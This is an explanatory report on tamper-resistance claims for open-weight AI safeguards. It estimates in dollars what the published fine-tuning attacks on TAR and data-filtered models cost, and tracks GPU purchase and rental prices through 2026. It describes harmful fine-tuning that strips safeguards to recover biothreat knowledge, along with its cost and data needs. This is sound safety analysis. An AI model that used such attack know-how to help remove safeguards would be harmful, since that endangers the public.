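# How falling fine-tuning costs affect durability claims for open-weight AI safeguards

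## What is a fixed-budget durability claim, and why does its date matter?

A fixed-budget durability claim is a statement that a safeguard inside an AI model withstands a stated amount of hostile retraining, without a date or price for that amount. Researchers make such claims about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Deep Ignorance* that their language models, trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject.

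If someone downloads one of these models in August 2030, five years after the paper came out, the file and the test result will be unchanged. But they won't be able to work out from the step count alone how much money, equipment and effort 10,000 steps would take, and they couldn't have done so in 2025 either.

### Weights, safeguards and tampering

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the numbers, and fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller body of text. Most fine-tuning is harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages as typical uses. But fine-tuning can also remove a safeguard.

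A safeguard for an open-weight model is a property of the weights that keeps the model from giving dangerous help. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and data filtering tries to keep the model from learning it in the first place. The protection has to be in the weights because people who run the model with their own software can leave out any external filter.

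Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal workings to undo a safeguard. Tamper resistance is how much tampering the safeguard withstands before the blocked capability returns. Measuring it requires a limit on the attacker's computing, since anyone with unlimited computing could train a new model without the safeguard. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore assume an attacker with "reasonable compute limits, such as fine-tuning for 500 steps", who will not use a significant fraction of the computing used in the original training. They specify no price or date in their threat model. Whether a limit is reasonable depends on the price of computing, which changes over time, so the assumption is implicitly tied to a date.

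### What a step measures

A step is one update of the weights. The training program takes a handful of texts, called a batch, and has the model predict each one token by token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). It then measures the errors and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the errors smaller, before moving on to the next batch.

Computation has its own unit, the FLOP: one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Every parameter takes part in a few operations for every token, so the total grows with both. O'Brien and colleagues use a common rule of thumb,

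C = 6 × P × D

where C is the number of FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. D is the number of steps, times the texts in a batch, times the tokens in a text. A step count supplies only one of those factors and leaves out P altogether. Here are three invented runs of 1,000 steps each:

| Run | Texts per step | Tokens per text | Parameters | Tokens in all | FLOP in all |
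|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 512 | 1 billion | 2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Middling | 16 | 2,048 | 7 billion | 33 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large | 128 | 2,048 | 70 billion | 262 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

The large run takes almost 9,000 times the computation of the small one, and a paper could describe either as "1,000 steps of fine-tuning".

Real papers differ about as much in how many texts they use per step. O'Brien and colleagues compared ten earlier tampering studies, whose largest batches ranged from 1 text to 128. The study with single-text batches ran the most steps, 3,000, so it went through 3,000 texts. Another stopped at 500 steps but used batches of up to 128, so its longest run may have gone through 64,000 texts.

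*Deep Ignorance* uses "step" for two very different amounts of training data. A step in the tampering test processed 16 texts of 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 tokens, while a step in the original training of the same models processed 4,194,304, which is 128 times as many. The whole tampering test used about 305 million tokens, equal to about 73 of the roughly 131,000 steps in the original training. The figure of 10,000 steps therefore makes the test sound bigger than it was, although the test was not weak, since all of its tokens dealt with the blocked subject and very few of the original ones did.

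People pay for rented computing by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one graphics processor for one hour. The number of FLOP in a GPU-hour depends on the processor's peak speed and on utilisation, the share of that peak that a training run achieves.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Bengio and colleagues explain that once the weights are public, no one can withdraw every copy. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has rehosted or kept on a disk. The developer may publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the dangerous capability has good reason to keep the old file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of risk after a release as international and irreversible,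 and warns against relying on prevention alone.

With a hosted model, by contrast, the operator keeps the weights on its own machines and users only send requests. The operator can therefore monitor what goes in and out, tighten a filter after an incident, close an account, or replace the model, and a fix reaches every user at once. Estimates of how well a hosted model's defences hold up also go out of date, but the operator can update the defences when that happens.

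The developer of an open-weight model has to choose a defence before release that will hold against attackers not yet known. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker moves second, inspecting the released weights and then picking a training budget to suit. The paper focuses on how long the attacker trains, but the attacker also chooses when to train. Because the released weights do not change, someone who cannot afford the training this year can store the file and return when hardware is cheaper or someone has published a better method. An attacker who waits goes without the capability in the meantime and may find that a newer model has made the old one pointless, but the decision to wait is still the attacker's.

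### What can change after release

The total cost of recovering the blocked capability at a given date is the circumvention cost. Roughly,

circumvention cost = (steps needed × FLOP per step × price per FLOP) + labour

provided that the attacker has a machine on which the training will run at all. Several of these terms can move while the weights stand still, and they do not all move for the same reasons.

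**The price of a FLOP** falls when new processors deliver more computation per dollar of hardware, a ratio known as price-performance. It can also rise. When many firms want the same processors, an hour of rental costs more but delivers no more computation. Rental prices rose in 2026. An attacker who rents processors may therefore pay more for the same job a year after a model's release than on release day.

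**Memory** determines whether a training run can start more than it determines the run's cost, because the weights and the working numbers that training keeps alongside them must fit on the processors. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory needed by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights frozen, while quantization does so by storing or computing numbers with fewer bits. Other methods save memory by doing extra computation. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token in their original training, about 39% more than the rule of thumb of 6, mainly because their software discarded intermediate results to save memory and recomputed them when needed. A method can therefore let more people attempt an attack while increasing the FLOP each attempt requires.

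**The speed of the software** matters because no training run reaches a processor's peak. In that original training, each processor, an Nvidia H100, ran at 558 trillion operations per second against a listed peak of 989 trillion, a utilisation of 56%. An attacker whose software reached only 14% would need four times as many GPU-hours for the same number of FLOP. When somebody publishes better software, that attacker's bill drops even if the hardware and its rental price stay the same.

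**The number of steps needed** is harder to determine than any of these, because a test shows only that certain attacks failed within a certain number of steps. O'Brien and colleagues think other kinds of tampering would likely extract more from their models than the kinds they tried, and they describe such tests as giving only a lower bound on the worst case. A method that appears in 2028 will work on weights from 2025 just as well as on new ones.

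**Labour** covers the skill to set up a training run and repair it when it breaks, and the work of collecting suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good text, more than computing, may be the bottleneck. If they are right, a barrier could outlast a large fall in the price of computing. But the labour required can drop suddenly, which hardware prices rarely do. Once one person has assembled and shared a dataset, the next attacker doesn't have to collect the text, and AI agents that write and debug code take over part of the engineering.

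The terms inside the bracket multiply, so if the price of a FLOP halves and a better method also halves the steps needed, the computing cost falls to a quarter. Labour is added to that, so when it makes up most of the total, even a steep fall in the price of computing barely changes the circumvention cost.

### The claim and the inference

"The safeguard withstood 10,000 steps" is a result about particular attacks on particular weights. Unless the test itself contained a mistake, the result remains true whatever happens later. Readers tend to infer from it that tampering is too costly for the people they are worried about. That inference depends on prices, methods and who those people are, so it can be true at release and false three years later even if the model has not changed.

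As the cost of fine-tuning changes over time, an attacker with a fixed budget can move into or out of the range that has been tested. In the simplest case, the attacker's budget buys exactly 10,000 steps in the year of release, and the safeguard has been tested up to that number. If the cost of a step then halves, the same budget buys 20,000 steps. The safeguard may well hold there too, but nobody has tested it. If the cost doubles instead, the budget buys only 5,000 steps, which is well within the tested range, at least for the attack methods that the test tried.

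Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open-weight models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning well past the point where harmfulness usually began to rise. In all 72 runs the defended model ended up more harmful than at release, though the rise was sometimes tiny, and one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. They conclude that resistance at one training budget "is not evidence of resistance at a larger one". Read literally, this seems too strong, because a safeguard that has barely moved after 10,000 steps is surely more likely to hold at 11,000 than one that failed at 100. They also did not test training-data filtering, the method behind the 10,000-step figure. But their results are a good reason not to extrapolate far beyond the tested budget, and a few years of falling prices could require extrapolating to several times that budget.

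In this instance the inference was shaky from the start. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run more at very little extra cost. They offer the number mainly as a comparison with earlier safeguards, which failed in less than a tenth as many steps. A step count is enough for that comparison, as long as the steps are of similar size, and a dollar figure would only add variation from rental prices. But a reader who wants to judge whether a particular attacker can afford the fine-tuning also needs to know the size of a step, the price of computing and the year.

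## Which budgets have safeguards been tested against, and what do they cost today?

At October 2026 rental prices, the computing for one of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks costs about $24 to $31. A 500-step attack like those run by Tamirisa and colleagues costs about a dollar. Both figures depend on guesses about how efficiently the attacker's software runs, but they are so low that even a tenfold error would hardly matter to someone planning serious harm. They also leave out most of what an attack would cost in practice. Most of these attacks failed, so neither figure is the cost of breaking a safeguard.

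### From steps to dollars

Turning a test into a price starts from the rule of thumb for FLOP and adds two small calculations:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, since processor speeds are per second and rentals are per hour. The filtered models have about 6.9 billion parameters, and each attack used 305 million tokens, so the computation comes to

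6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the attack takes 8.9 GPU-hours. At October 2026 rental prices of roughly $2.74 to $3.53 per GPU-hour, it costs $24 to $31.

The 40% is a reasonable guess. The original training of these models ran at about 40% of peak, not counting the recomputation done to save memory, but it used a cluster of 128 H100s and purpose-built software. Somebody fine-tuning on one or two rented processors may well do worse.

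O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s rather than H100s. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. That makes 34 GPU-hours, but it isn't clear whether this covers one attack or all four that each model went through. Utilisation would be about 10% of peak for one attack, or roughly 35% to 42% for all four. The lower end of that range allows for the two attacks that used LoRA, which skips part of the computation. The higher utilisation is more normal, but research code often runs slowly, so 10% is quite possible too.

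| Assumption about one attack | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 to $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation | 8.9 | $24 to $31 |
| 20% utilisation | 17.7 | $49 to $63 |
| The reported 34 GPU-hours cover one attack | 34 | $93 to $120 |

A figure of about $200 is also cited for the same 10,000 steps. The easiest way to get it is to assign all 34 GPU-hours to a single attack and charge about $5.90 an hour, which would be high for an H100 today but less surprising for an H200 from an expensive provider. At today's H100 rates, a single attack would cost $200 only if the software ran at 5% or 6% of peak. The figure could also cover six or seven attacks at 40% utilisation. The gap between $30 and $200 therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about utilisation, the hourly rate and the number of runs, none of which is a property of the safeguard.

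A more serious problem is that either number could be mistaken for the cost of circumvention. The $24 to $31 is the most an attacker could spend on computing and still be within the range that has been tested. The test ended at 10,000 steps, when the filtered models had still not caught up with the unfiltered one, so recovering the knowledge by that route would cost more than the run, by an unknown amount. Another route could cost less.

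### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues built a safeguard called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It involves repeatedly attacking the model during training and adjusting the weights to make the attacks less effective.

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It was first given an ordinary safeguard, which scrambled its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading) whenever the text concerned a blocked subject. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, the safeguard lowered the model's score from 70.5% to 27.3%. Fine-tuning attacks then raised the average score to 61.6%.

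The second stage, which ran for 750 rounds, was meant to fix this. In each round, the training program fine-tuned the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checked at intervals how well the attack was working. It then calculated what change to the attacked weights would have made the attack less successful, and applied that change to the weights from before the attack. A separate penalty discouraged any loss of ordinary ability, because training could otherwise make the model resist tampering by making it useless.

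TAR approximates how a change in the released weights would affect the model 64 updates later. Calculating this exactly would require tracing the effect back through every update, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the original weights, and assumes that a change that helps after the shift also helps before it.

The definition of a bad outcome for the attacker mattered a lot. When the researchers trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, meaning the model's error on the attacker's training text, it learned to produce a huge error in the attacker's first few steps. The error then fell quickly and the attack proceeded as usual. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens. A model with maximum entropy treats each of its roughly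 128,000 tokens as equally likely, so its predictions are useless. Training the model to have high entropy after a simulated attack kept the attacker's error high throughout that attack.

The simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps, but the finished safeguard withstood attacks several times longer. The researchers compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer ones made the safeguard hold up for longer. They chose 64 as a compromise with computing cost. Even at that length, 750 rounds add up to 48,000 steps of simulated attack, 96 times as many as in a single 500-step attack on the finished model. The defender has to pay for all of these steps before release, while an attacker pays only for the attacks they decide to run.

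### How thousands of steps became hundreds

The first release of the TAR paper made a much stronger claim than the current version. Its abstract said that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the text reported up to 28 test attacks, the longest lasting 5,000 steps. The revised version, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, changes "thousands" to "hundreds" and reports up to 26 attacks, which last 500 steps by default. The original list had exactly two 5,000-step attacks, so dropping them would account for the decrease from 28 to 26.

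A software fault led to the revision. Fine-tuning shuffles the training texts, and their order affects the final weights. To test a safeguard fairly, the attacks should use orders that it did not encounter during its own training. Tamirisa and colleagues had set different random seeds for this purpose, but a component of the Hugging Face software they used to load data replaced those seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks presented texts in the same orders as the simulated attacks used to train the safeguard.

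An outside group, Qi and colleagues, had already found in 2024 that TAR's success at 1,000 steps depended on the shuffling order. With the fault corrected, the TAR researchers saw the same thing. They repeated a 1,000-step attack five times, each with a different order, and the attacker's error stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five. After that the runs diverged. (They also fixed an unrelated problem, in which dangerous material had leaked into the data meant to preserve ordinary ability.)

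The publicly corrected results still show that TAR improves on earlier safeguards. Biosecurity scores after attack averaged 35.2% with TAR, against 61% to 66% with four other safeguards and 70.5% with none. For chemical security and cybersecurity, TAR's scores after attack were 27.1% and 28.6%, close to guessing. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points on average. Attacks that differed enough from the simulated ones sometimes succeeded, which the averages don't show.

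TAR did less well at protecting refusals. In a test that used known jailbreaks, the refusal-trained model complied with 14.7% of harmful requests before tampering and 72.5% after fine-tuning. With TAR, the model complied with 63.9% after fine-tuning. These attacks made ten passes over 541 example conversations, or only about 170 steps at 32 conversations per step.

The revision lowered the threat model's example of a reasonable limit on the attacker's computing from a range of 1,000 to 5,000 steps to 500 steps. Computing hadn't become more expensive for attackers in the meantime. The limit was lowered because the result had changed, so it isn't independent evidence of what attackers can do.

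### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data instead. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms associated with biological threats and flagged documents containing at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in the final one. A milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and put the harmless ones back. Even the most elaborate filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

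They then trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on specialised biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Many of its questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, and kept 868. In a second version of the test, the model rates each of the four options separately, without seeing the others.

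On the 868 harder questions, where guessing would give 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% before any attack and the filtered models scored about 34% to 35%. This leaves a fairly narrow range for measuring lost or regained knowledge, mainly because the unfiltered model's score was low to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a commercial model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same questions. The researchers had stopped training once their model reached 50% on the full question set and used the rest of their computing for filtering experiments.

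The filtered models resisted attacks better than the alternatives in every comparison but one, though this doesn't mean their scores stayed constant over 10,000 steps. The main alternative was circuit breaking, a method that changes a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activations. Even fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The exception was an attack that manipulated the model's activations directly. It was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version with separate ratings, and the researchers suspect that it taught the model tricks for multiple choice and not much biology.

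Filtering also clearly failed when a question came with a passage that contained the answer, because the filtered models could use the passage about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences held when the attack combined the passage with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right passage may not need the model's help much. This is a fair point for isolated facts, but less so for a capable model that can combine many passages into a plan. The 10,000-step result applies to knowledge stored in the model, and it doesn't carry over to what the model can do with documents supplied in the prompt.

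### The tested budgets side by side

A typical TAR attack processed 64 texts per step, and the paper gives a length of 256 tokens per text for some of the datasets. The TAR costs in the table also rest on the assumption that all texts were that long. If they were 2,048 tokens long, as in the test of the filtered models, the costs would be eight times as high.

| Claim | Steps | Tokens per attack | Parameters | H100-hours | Computing cost, October 2026 |
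|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, first release | 5,000 | 82 million | 8 billion | 2.8 | $8 to $10 |
| TAR, revised text | 500 | 8 million | 8 billion | 0.3 | $0.76 to $0.97 |
| Filtered training data | 10,000 | 305 million | 6.9 billion | 8.9 | $24 to $31 |

The durability claim for filtering covers 20 times as many fine-tuning steps as the revised TAR claim, about 37 times as many tokens, and about 32 times as much compute. The compute ratio is lower than the token ratio because the filtered models are slightly smaller.

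O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks with those in ten earlier studies and concluded that their own were the largest, including when measured by steps multiplied by texts per step. For TAR, they used the revised figure of 500 steps. Counting TAR's abandoned 5,000-step attacks would reverse the order on that measure, because those attacks went through 320,000 texts, twice the 160,000 in the filtering test, though probably with fewer tokens in total.

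The other studies in that comparison were cheaper still. The largest, measured by steps multiplied by texts per step, would have processed at most 64,000 texts. Even with 2,048 tokens per text and an 8-billion-parameter model, such a run would cost $12 to $16 today. At the other extreme, Hu and colleagues (2024) stopped at 8 steps of at most 4 texts each, which an H100 would finish in about eight seconds under the same assumptions. That was reasonable, since attacks on the safeguards of the time needed very few steps. But it means that, for most of its short history, the field has measured tamper resistance on very small budgets.

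All of these models are small by current standards, and cost grows with size. The same 305 million tokens would cost about $250 to $320 on a model with 70 billion parameters. Many of the largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights, so the formula should count only that fraction. If the software ran equally well, attacking a model with a trillion parameters, 30 billion of which handle any given token, would cost about $106 to $136, less than half as much as attacking the 70-billion model. The software probably wouldn't run as well, because the weights alone would fill 25 H100s (2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter), and coordinating that many processors is difficult and wastes time. The computing cost therefore understates how hard it is to attack very large models. It also doesn't show whether a larger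 model needs more or fewer steps.

### When the developer plays the attacker

OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, concerns how dangerous the models could become after fine-tuning, rather than how many steps a safeguard could withstand. To test this, Wallace and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful capability, using the training resources of a leading AI developer.

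A step-count claim is reassuring only if attackers stay near the tested budget, and the tested budgets are tiny. A developer that puts serious effort into attacking its own model is much more likely to have spent more, and used more skill, than the attackers people worry about. If the worst version it produces is still not very dangerous, cheaper computing shouldn't change that for some time.

As O'Brien and colleagues note, the study described extensive fine-tuning attacks but didn't report the number of examples, steps or texts per step. Without those numbers, an outsider can't use the formula to calculate what the attack would have cost in 2025 or would cost now, and so can't estimate when an ordinary criminal group might be able to afford it. There may be good reasons to withhold these details, since they describe a successful way of making a model more dangerous. But a total in GPU-hours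 or dollars would reveal very little, and it would let readers make that estimate.

The two kinds of claim also fail differently. If somebody fine-tunes the model past 10,000 steps and recovers the knowledge, anyone can check that the safeguard has failed. A worst-case claim fails when somebody produces a more dangerous version of the model than the developer did, perhaps with a method or dataset that didn't exist at the time. Falling prices make this more likely because more people can try, but such a claim doesn't depend mainly on price.

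### What the price of one run leaves out

The dollar figures above are for a single run that works technically the first time. Real projects take more runs, and the two academic studies give a rough idea of how many. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated each attack three times with different seeds. With 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity, that makes 222 runs, or about 61 H100-hours and $170 to $215 on the table's assumptions. This total covers only the final TAR models. Earlier versions broke under some of the attacks, and the researchers patched and retested them.

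An attacker also has to search for settings that work. If that took 20 full-length attempts, the computing for the filtered models would cost about $490 to $630. In practice, most attempts could be much shorter, since poor settings often show early on. The search therefore multiplies the cost, perhaps by ten or twenty, but a great many people could still afford it.

Fine-tuning data can cost far more than computing. The attacks on the filtered models drew on a specialist collection of 24,453 documents that other researchers had assembled for the WMDP project. Those researchers reported spending over $200,000 on the project's datasets and tests, but only part of that went to the fine-tuning text, because the project also included test questions and covered more than biology. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good fine-tuning data would likely cost "potentially tens of thousands of dollars",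 plus a significant amount of expert time. Even $20,000 would be more than 600 times the cost of the computing. They add that a truly dangerous collection could be harder to build than the fairly harmless one used in these attacks.

The $20,000 is what it cost careful researchers to produce a dataset fit for publication, and nobody knows how good the text has to be for an attack to succeed. Adding it to the $30 therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the circumvention cost. The researchers say that the relation between the effort put into such data and its effectiveness is not well understood. An attacker might succeed with much cruder text, or might find that no affordable collection is good enough.

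An attacker also needs to know whether the attack has worked. A researcher can score the model on a multiple-choice test in minutes, but someone who wants practical help needs to know whether the model's instructions are correct, and a high score on WMDP-Bio doesn't establish that. Checking them takes expert knowledge of one's own or a laboratory, and GPU-hours don't measure the cost of either. An attacker who has neither may end up with a model that gives confident wrong answers and be unable to tell.

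Labour is probably the largest cost after data. If an engineer's time is worth $100 an hour (an invented figure), one eight-hour day of setting up software and fixing errors costs $800, as much as 25 to 33 of the 10,000-step runs. On these numbers, a study that reports only computing costs leaves out nearly all of an attacker's expenses. The true cost of an attack today is much higher than $30, which helps a safeguard last, but most of that cost is data and labour, which can become cheap even if processor prices stay the same.

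### Where the budgets came from

None of these budgets came from an estimate of what attackers can spend. If the two academic studies had started from, say, a group with $10,000 and worked out how many steps that would buy, their tests would have looked very different. At today's H100 prices, that group could run the whole 10,000-step attack on a filtered model more than 300 times.

The researchers' own budgets partly explain why they didn't test longer attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues chose the length of their simulated attacks partly to save computing, and that choice limited how long the safeguard would hold. O'Brien and colleagues' main expense was training models from scratch, under a computing contract worth $476,000 in total. They left TAR out of their comparison partly because it takes so much computing to apply. But they could have afforded a longer attack. Running ten times as many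 steps on one model would cost $240 to $310 at today's prices, less than 0.1% of the contract's value, although repeating that four times for every model would have occupied their processors for weeks.

The numbers seem to have been set for more mundane reasons. TAR's 500 steps is roughly the point up to which the corrected results held. The 10,000 steps correspond to two passes through the WMDP collection, though that figure is probably approximate, since 305 million tokens would fill only about 9,300 batches of the stated size. Both figures also had to look good next to earlier work. These are sensible ways to design an experiment, and neither paper presents them as anything else, but we can't learn much about attackers from the resulting numbers.

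The assumption behind TAR, that nobody would use a significant fraction of the original training computation on an attack, is the only limit in either study that refers to an attacker's means. The tests stayed far below that limit. For the filtered models, 1% of the original training would be 5.5 billion tokens, or about 168,000 steps of the size used in the attacks. An attack of that length would cost roughly $440 to $560 today and be about 18 times as long as the published test. If it used the same documents, it would repeat each one 36 times, and the model would probably learn very little from the later passes. An attacker with $500 can already buy far more steps than anyone tested, but would need much more text for the extra steps to be useful.

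## Is computing getting cheaper for someone who fine-tunes a model?

Whether computing is getting cheaper for someone who fine-tunes a model depends on whether they buy, rent or already own a processor. New data-centre chips deliver far more computation per dollar of purchase price than the chips on sale in 2023. Hourly rents for data-centre chips fell until late 2025 but have risen since. Renting an H100 cost roughly 35% to 40% more in October 2026 than in January. People who already own a suitable graphics card pay for little besides electricity, so neither trend affects them much.

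For short fine-tuning runs, the rental price of a chip and the cost of using a card one already owns are more relevant than the purchase price. The 10,000-step attack on a filtered model, for example, takes about nine hours on an H100, and hardly anyone would buy a data-centre chip for that. The best-known figures on falling computing costs, however, are for purchase prices.

### What buyers of new chips get for a dollar

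Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, estimated in 2026 that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

For each quarter, Epoch adds up the computing speed of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid for them, in dollars adjusted for inflation:

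price-performance = sum of (peak speed × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The data cover 24 kinds of chip. Chips run faster when they compute with numbers that have fewer bits, so Epoch multiplies each speed by the number of bits in the number format used. Otherwise a chip could look better just because its maker quoted the speed for a shorter format.

The sales-weighted average of speed per dollar rose mostly because buyers switched to better chips, rather than because existing chips got cheaper. Epoch prices an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought only about 25% more speed at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. Nvidia's newer GB300, from the Blackwell generation, gave 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100 and accounted for just over half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025.

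Price-performance grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. The 49% figure comes from fitting one line through both periods, so it doesn't describe either well. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, which is another reason not to rely on the exact number.

An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year. The study counted each model once, regardless of how many units were sold, and its researchers thought a doubling time below two years was implausible given their data. The recent rate is faster, but the change in method may explain part of the difference.

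Epoch's data has several limits as a guide to fine-tuning costs. It uses peak speeds, which real training runs don't reach. Its prices cover the chip or module but not the server, and it counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart based on Epoch's data, includes a similar warning that it leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

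Epoch's series also stops at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a new price series for AI servers gave a median asking price of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per processor. One seller was asking $179,000 for a bare board with eight H100s, or about $22,400 per processor. If that listing is typical, nearly half the price of a complete server pays for other parts, assembly and the seller's margin. Servers with the newer B300 cost 1.68 times as much per processor as H100 servers, but Hashrate Index says the difference in performance is larger. Someone buying new equipment in 2026 therefore still got more computation per dollar from the B300.

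Used chips haven't become cheaper. Barkr (2026) tracks resale prices while holding the processor model constant, and its index was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024.

### Rents fell for two years and then rose

The longest public record of H100 rental prices comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm. It publishes its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* with a price history that separates one-year contracts from a composite of many kinds of rental. The contract ranges below exclude the cheapest quarter and the most expensive quarter of prices.

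| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70 to $3.40 | – |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50 to $3.10 | $5.78 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $1.90 to $2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50 to $2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00 to $2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 | – |

The midpoint price for one-year contracts fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21% a year. Short-term rents started higher and fell faster. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an article on plans for computing futures, puts the rent for an H100 at $8 an hour in early 2024 and under $2 in late 2025.

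The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). This returned it to about its mid-2024 level. Most people in the market had expected prices to keep falling because Blackwell chips would make the H100 obsolete. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

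SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. AI agents that work through long tasks use far more computing than chatbots, and image and video generators added to demand. Open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 also became popular, and the people running them needed processors. This helped raise the price of tampering with open-weight models, at least for a while.

Supply was also tight, partly because of memory. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the ordinary working memory in servers, were heading for about five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the cost of parts had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or dropped their expansion plans. Customers who already had processors kept them. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has a stake in its account of the shortage, but other data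 also show that prices rose over the year.

Ornn, a company that brokers computing capacity, publishes another index. In October 2026, Asianet Newsable reported on an analysis of Ornn's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, about 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 (a workstation card) and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 rented for more than at the start of the year.

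The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives different percentages from the same firm's analysis: 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 73% for the RTX PRO 6000, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. The two sets may not measure the same thing. According to Asianet Newsable, the analysis also found that rents were 9% to 143% above what steady depreciation over six years would predict, which matches the lowest and highest figures in the Russian list. If the Russian article wrongly presents that comparison as the change since January, the H100's rise was 35%.

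That smaller figure fits the other evidence better. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's hourly index, compiled from about 100 sources, put the H100 at just under $2 in January. By October it had risen about 40% to $2.77, according to Al Bayan.

Nobody knows how long the shortage will last. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two investors declined to invest in computing-futures start-ups partly because the shortage might be temporary. FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) forecast that newer, more efficient chips would lower H200 rental prices, although it allowed for spikes in demand. In June, when it was written, an H200 rented for $3.47 to $3.78 an hour on Ornn's index.

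### Why the indexes disagree

The indexes moved differently in the first quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis' one-year contract prices rose by about a third between January and March, while its composite index stayed at about $2.80. On Ornn's index, rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level before recovering, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*.

The indexes differ partly because they count different things. A one-year contract is a private deal, usually for many processors, and its price is known mainly from surveys of buyers and sellers. Advertised on-demand rates are easy to collect but slow to change. According to SemiAnalysis, providers tend to fix an hourly price and let the number of idle processors vary, so in a shortage they run out of processors before they raise prices. Its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February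 2026, while the composite index barely moved.
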